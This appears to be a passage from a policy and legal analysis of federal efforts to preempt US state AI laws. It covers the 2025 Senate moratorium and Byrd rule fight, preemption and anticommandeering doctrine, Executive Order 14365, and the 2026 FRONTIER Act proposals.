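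By June 30, Cruz's office had taken a similar position, saying that states could lose earlier BEAD money only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department ran BEAD, had posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". An optional program would have done that only if every state joined, so the post made Cantwell's suspicion more reasonable.

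This dispute matters for test D. The best defense of the Senate text was that it set terms for new spending and left states a choice. If the department could have used the older $42.45 billion to apply the condition to every state, the condition would have worked much like the House ban, with only $500 million in new spending to justify it.

MacDonough may have had the same concern. According to the Center for American Progress, Bloomberg reported on June 26 that MacDonough had told Cruz the text might violate the rules and advised him to rewrite it. MacDonough approved a new draft on June 27, the day it was released. The center said the redraft fixed nearly every problem it had raised, though some wording might still bring in the older funds. Cantwell also raised a new objection, that Lutnick could assign the new money by formula and refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the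 state accepted its share. Cruz's office said Cantwell's office was "still wrong".

### Could companies have enforced the moratorium?

Another objection was that private parties could probably have enforced the moratorium in court. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argue in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that subsection (q) was worded as a flat prohibition and did not make loss of funding the only penalty. Courts had allowed private parties to sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An AI company could therefore probably have asked a federal court to declare that a state could not enforce its AI law, or used the moratorium as a defense when the state sued.

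Arnold and Bullock accepted that a state's promise not to enforce AI laws could be a valid term of a grant. They argued that letting outsiders enforce that promise could not be one, because the lawsuits would come long after the state took the money, involve companies that were not parties to the grant, and invalidate laws in ways unrelated to federal spending. The deletion check supports them, because the same states could have received the same money for the same promise if Congress had made withdrawal or denial of the new funding the only remedy, as they proposed.

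Cruz's side could have replied that the bill created no express right to sue, and that a court might have treated subsection (q) as an ordinary grant condition. That reply raises fair doubt about what courts would have done, but it does not explain why the grant needed the broader wording. Arnold and Bullock wrote their memo on June 26. They believed that MacDonough, the parliamentarian, had not ruled on the point, and they considered it still relevant to the June 30 text. Her approval on June 27 could mean that the argument failed or that nobody had made it to her.

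### The vote to strike

"The issue is settled," Cruz said after the second ruling, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The ruling removed the 60-vote obstacle, but a senator can also propose an amendment to strike a provision, which needs only a simple majority. If every Democrat voted for such an amendment, it would need four Republican votes to pass. Three Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had already objected publicly. *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists the conservative Heritage Foundation, the labor federation AFL-CIO and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents outside Congress.

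Cruz and Blackburn reached a compromise by June 30. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. But those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and a law written specifically against AI imitations of singers might well have failed that condition. The compromise kept the link to the $500 million, so the Byrd rule analysis changed little.

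On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, then passed H.R. 1 later that day. The House gave the bill final approval on July 3, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senate Parliamentarian determination on applicability of Byrd Rule*.

The moratorium passed its procedural review but lost a political vote. Under the Byrd rule, 41 senators could have kept it out of the bill even if the other 59 wanted it, but on July 1 almost every senator voted to remove it. The Senate made no formal ruling on whether a reconciliation bill can pay states to suspend their laws, so supporters could try the same drafting again, and opponents could raise the same objections.

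The margin is also a poor measure of opposition to federal preemption. Cruz had written the Senate version, and Bernie Moreno of Ohio had argued publicly that the country could not have "a patchwork of 50 states". Only one senator voted against the amendment, so at least one of them did not vote to keep the moratorium.

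## How can federal law override state AI laws, and what limits apply?

Had the moratorium become law, judges would have had to work out which state laws it stopped and whether Congress had the power to stop them. They would have started with the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". CRS attorneys Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, explain how federal law can displace state law:

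- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides.
- Field preemption: Federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer Congress left states no room. Nuclear safety is an example. Even state laws that agree with federal law then fall.
- Conflict preemption: Nobody can obey both laws, or the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, no seller could comply with both.

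Under obstacle preemption, a federal minimum standard can also prevent states from requiring more. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a state negligence claim over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints. In 2011 it allowed a similar claim about rear seatbelts because giving carmakers a choice about those belts had not been a significant federal objective.

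Congress can protect state laws with a savings clause. Some clauses preserve state laws that are consistent with the federal statute, and others allow companies to be held liable under state law even when they comply with federal law. A savings clause does not always protect state law, however. In *Geier*, the Court found an implied conflict even though the car safety statute had a savings clause.

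Courts have also applied a presumption against preemption, assuming that federal law does not override the states' traditional powers unless Congress clearly intended it to. But the Supreme Court has used the presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 suggested that it does not apply to express preemption. According to Adkins and colleagues, the federal appeals courts covering California and Colorado have followed that suggestion. These two states, which have the best-known AI laws, could therefore expect the presumption to give them little protection from an explicit federal ban.

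No federal statute regulates AI broadly, so there is little basis for arguing that federal law already occupies the field. Congress would have to pass new legislation to override state AI laws wholesale.

### The same claim under two federal statutes

Lawsuits over health insurance show how much those words matter. The Congressional Research Service's August 2026 Legal Sidebar describes patients who allege that insurers used algorithms to deny coverage without proper medical review. In one case, an algorithm allegedly let physicians reject claims in batches. The patients sued under state laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Every state has such a law, and many resemble the federal statute that the FTC enforces.

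Two federal district courts rejected these claims against Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. The Medicare statute expressly preempts state standards for such plans. The patients' breach of contract claims were allowed to proceed. In a case against a private insurer, however, the court allowed similar consumer claims under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which governs employee benefits.

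ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" benefit plans, language the Supreme Court has called conspicuous for its breadth, but its savings clause preserves state insurance regulation. The cases are at an early stage, and no court has decided whether the insurers did anything wrong. Still, patients with similar complaints about an algorithm had different rights depending on which federal statute governed their insurance.

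### Which laws would the House text have stopped?

The House version of the moratorium barred states from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted provisions that carried a criminal penalty. It also exempted requirements in generally applicable laws, if those requirements treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions.

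The House text would clearly have preempted Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which was not generally applicable because it imposed duties on companies for building or using high-risk AI systems, and which relied on civil enforcement. The replacement act avoids the term "artificial intelligence", but it would still have been preempted because the House text also covered software that produces a score or recommendation to influence a human decision. Colorado could have kept enforcing its ordinary civil rights laws, which forbid a discriminatory refusal whether a manager or a program makes it.

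A disclosure rule such as California's AB 2013, which covers training data, is a harder case. California could have argued that the rule does not limit or restrict AI, since a developer may still train and sell the same model. It could also have argued for a narrow reading of "otherwise regulating", because courts sometimes interpret a broad phrase at the end of a list in light of the narrower words before it. But the House text would have let states impose documentation requirements on AI only through generally applicable laws, and the drafters would have had no reason to mention documentation if the ban did not cover it. AB 2013 applies only to AI, so California would probably have lost.

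A general consumer protection statute, which applies to chatbot companies and car dealers alike, had the best chance of surviving. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines partly because the antitrust law covered all businesses, not just gas companies. The word "regulating" is also narrower than "related to", the wording of the Airline Deregulation Act. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Court held that the Act blocked claims based on Illinois's general consumer fraud law.

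Companies could still have contested the use of general laws against AI. A state might have struggled to prove equal treatment for a companion chatbot, because it is hard to identify an older system with comparable functions. If an attorney general had issued detailed AI guidelines under a general statute, companies could also have objected that the guidelines themselves regulated AI. The text allowed an even stricter reading, because "and" joined the exception for generally applicable laws to a condition that the law's main purpose be to ease the use of AI. If a law had to meet both requirements, no ordinary consumer statute would have qualified for the exception, and such a statute would have survived only if a court decided that it did not regulate AI.

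The criminal exception would have protected many state laws against sexual deepfakes. It would also have given states a way to avoid preemption of other AI laws. Colorado, for example, might have preserved its AI Act by making violations a misdemeanor, although the text left unclear whether the state could then have brought civil cases under the same provisions.

### Can Congress forbid enforcement without regulating anyone?

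The anticommandeering doctrine prevents Congress from ordering states to pass laws or not to pass them. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court explained that a valid preemption provision must be "best read" as restricting private parties or giving them rights.

Critics of the moratorium thought it failed this test. The House text barred states from enforcing certain laws but contained no federal rule for AI companies that a state law might contradict. In their view, Congress may replace state rules with its own but may not simply order states to stop enforcing theirs.

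In *Moratoria After Murphy*, an essay for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Riggs argues that Congress has this power but calls broad preemption without a federal standard a bad idea. The Airline Deregulation Act also restricts what states may "enact or enforce", and the *Murphy* Court approved it on the ground that it gives airlines a federal right, so the wording of the ban does not by itself make it invalid. Adkins and colleagues describe the airline provision in the same way.

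Riggs then disputes the claim that preemption needs an accompanying set of federal rules. No Supreme Court decision has struck down an express preemption clause for lacking such rules, and Congress can create a right without regulating the people who hold it. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts. A moratorium would give people a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state laws. Courts also invalidate state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce even when Congress has enacted nothing, and Riggs reasons that Congress can do by statute what the Commerce Clause does by itself.

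The critics can cite *Murphy* in reply. The Court wrote that every form of preemption rests on a federal law that regulates private conduct, and it described airlines as free to act subject to certain federal constraints. Airlines still had federal regulators after 1978, while AI developers under the moratorium would have had few rules specific to them.

Riggs has the better argument, mainly because the moratorium would have released AI companies from state duties, whereas the betting provision gave nobody a freedom and kept bookmakers under state prohibitions. The House exceptions, which Riggs does not discuss, strengthen this argument because they left companies subject to general law and protected them mostly from laws that singled out AI. Riggs also defends a ban on only new state laws, under which people's rights would vary by state because older laws would remain in force. The House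 text avoided this difficulty by suspending both old and new laws. But no court has ruled on a moratorium of this kind.

Congress can avoid the question by making federal funding conditional on states' agreement, as the Senate version tried to do. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a funding condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the spending and not be coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found it coercive to threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program. A condition on $500 million in new broadband grants would probably not have been coercive, though states could have argued that chatbot laws are unrelated to building broadband networks. Threatening grants that states had already won would have been more legally doubtful, even though the broadband program, BEAD, is far smaller than Medicaid.

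### What the December 2025 order can do

After Congress declined to act, President Trump tried to reach some of the same results through federal agencies. The text of Executive Order 14365 is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directs:

- the attorney general to create, within 30 days, an AI Litigation Task Force that works only on challenges to state AI laws (the Justice Department did so in January 2026);
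- the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and to deny states that have them any BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows;
- other agencies to consider requiring states that seek discretionary grants not to enact or enforce such laws;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful output.

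The order cannot displace a state law by itself because it is an instruction to federal officials. A federal statute can, and so can an agency regulation if a statute gives the agency that power. The president in effect conceded this by asking his advisers to draft preemption legislation. The task force can win only if a judge finds that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The Justice Department's intervention against Colorado's AI Act has so far led to a pause but no ruling. The grant conditions have less legal support than the Senate's version would have had, because Congress considered putting such a condition in the BEAD statute but removed it.

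The FTC has gone furthest in claiming that existing law is enough to preempt state AI laws. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

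EPIC's statement is too broad if it means that no FTC rule could preempt state law, but it is a strong objection to preemption by policy statement. A company would need to show a real conflict, for instance that Colorado forced it to deceive its customers. The state's replacement act no longer contains the duty to prevent discrimination that prompted this complaint. Adkins and colleagues note that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have also doubted that an agency's policy can preempt state law at all. The Congressional Research Service's Sidebar adds that federal and state governments have long regulated consumer protection side by side, which makes broad preemption less common in that area.

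### The 2026 bills

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different approach on June 4, 2026. Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, developers of the most advanced models would have federal duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, reporting of critical safety incidents, whistleblower protection and a system of independent verification organizations. Because the draft regulates private companies, it largely avoids the anticommandeering objection.

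The scope of the draft Great American AI Act's bar on state laws was not entirely clear. The bar could displace several state laws on developers, including three aimed at frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much.

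The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill's lightest duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish and follow a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed outside body to continuously assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

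In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. All three already exist, so the sponsors presumably take "new" to mean additional to the federal duties. The wording could lead to litigation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue under the federal act. The bill also preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors.

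| State law | House moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI laws | Unenforceable | Mostly enforceable, since they regulate use | Enforceable |
| California AB 2013, on training data | Probably unenforceable | Disputed; the data is part of development | Probably enforceable |
| California SB 53, on catastrophic risk | Unenforceable | Probably unenforceable | Largely unenforceable |
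| General consumer protection statute | Probably enforceable | Enforceable | Enforceable |

Trahan has since moved further toward the states. A new summary that Trahan released on November 19 calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted, Broadband Breakfast reported. SB 53 requires no outside audits, so much of it might still count as weaker. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective. Congress has given such decisions to federal agencies before. Under a statute on telephone billing, the FTC decides whether a state law is inconsistent with federal law, and it may not find an inconsistency if the state law protects consumers better.

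### National rules or state rules?

The case for national uniformity is strongest for the development of large models. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rule for people who have no vote there. If states disagree about how to test or secure a model, the company cannot easily build a separate one for each. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, and federal agencies have intelligence and technical staff that no state can match. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues against a patchwork of state laws only for catastrophic-risk rules, where that argument works best. The argument is much weaker for laws like Colorado's, because employers and lenders already follow different state rules on hiring and credit, and adjusting a notice to applicants costs far less than retraining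 a model.

The best argument for state authority is that Congress has not acted and may not act soon, so a ban on state laws would leave people with only the protection general law provides. States can also try rules and correct them, as Colorado did when it replaced its act before enforcing it. The FRONTIER Act benefited from this process, since its computing threshold and definition of catastrophic risk closely follow SB 53, which California had enacted ten months earlier. If the House moratorium had passed, California could have enacted SB 53 but not enforced it, and Congress would have had less to draw on.

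As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

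Democrats are set to control both chambers of the new Congress, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. That favors a bill with floor preemption over another moratorium. But any such bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, whose executive order calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Meanwhile, the order and the state laws that no court has blocked remain in force.
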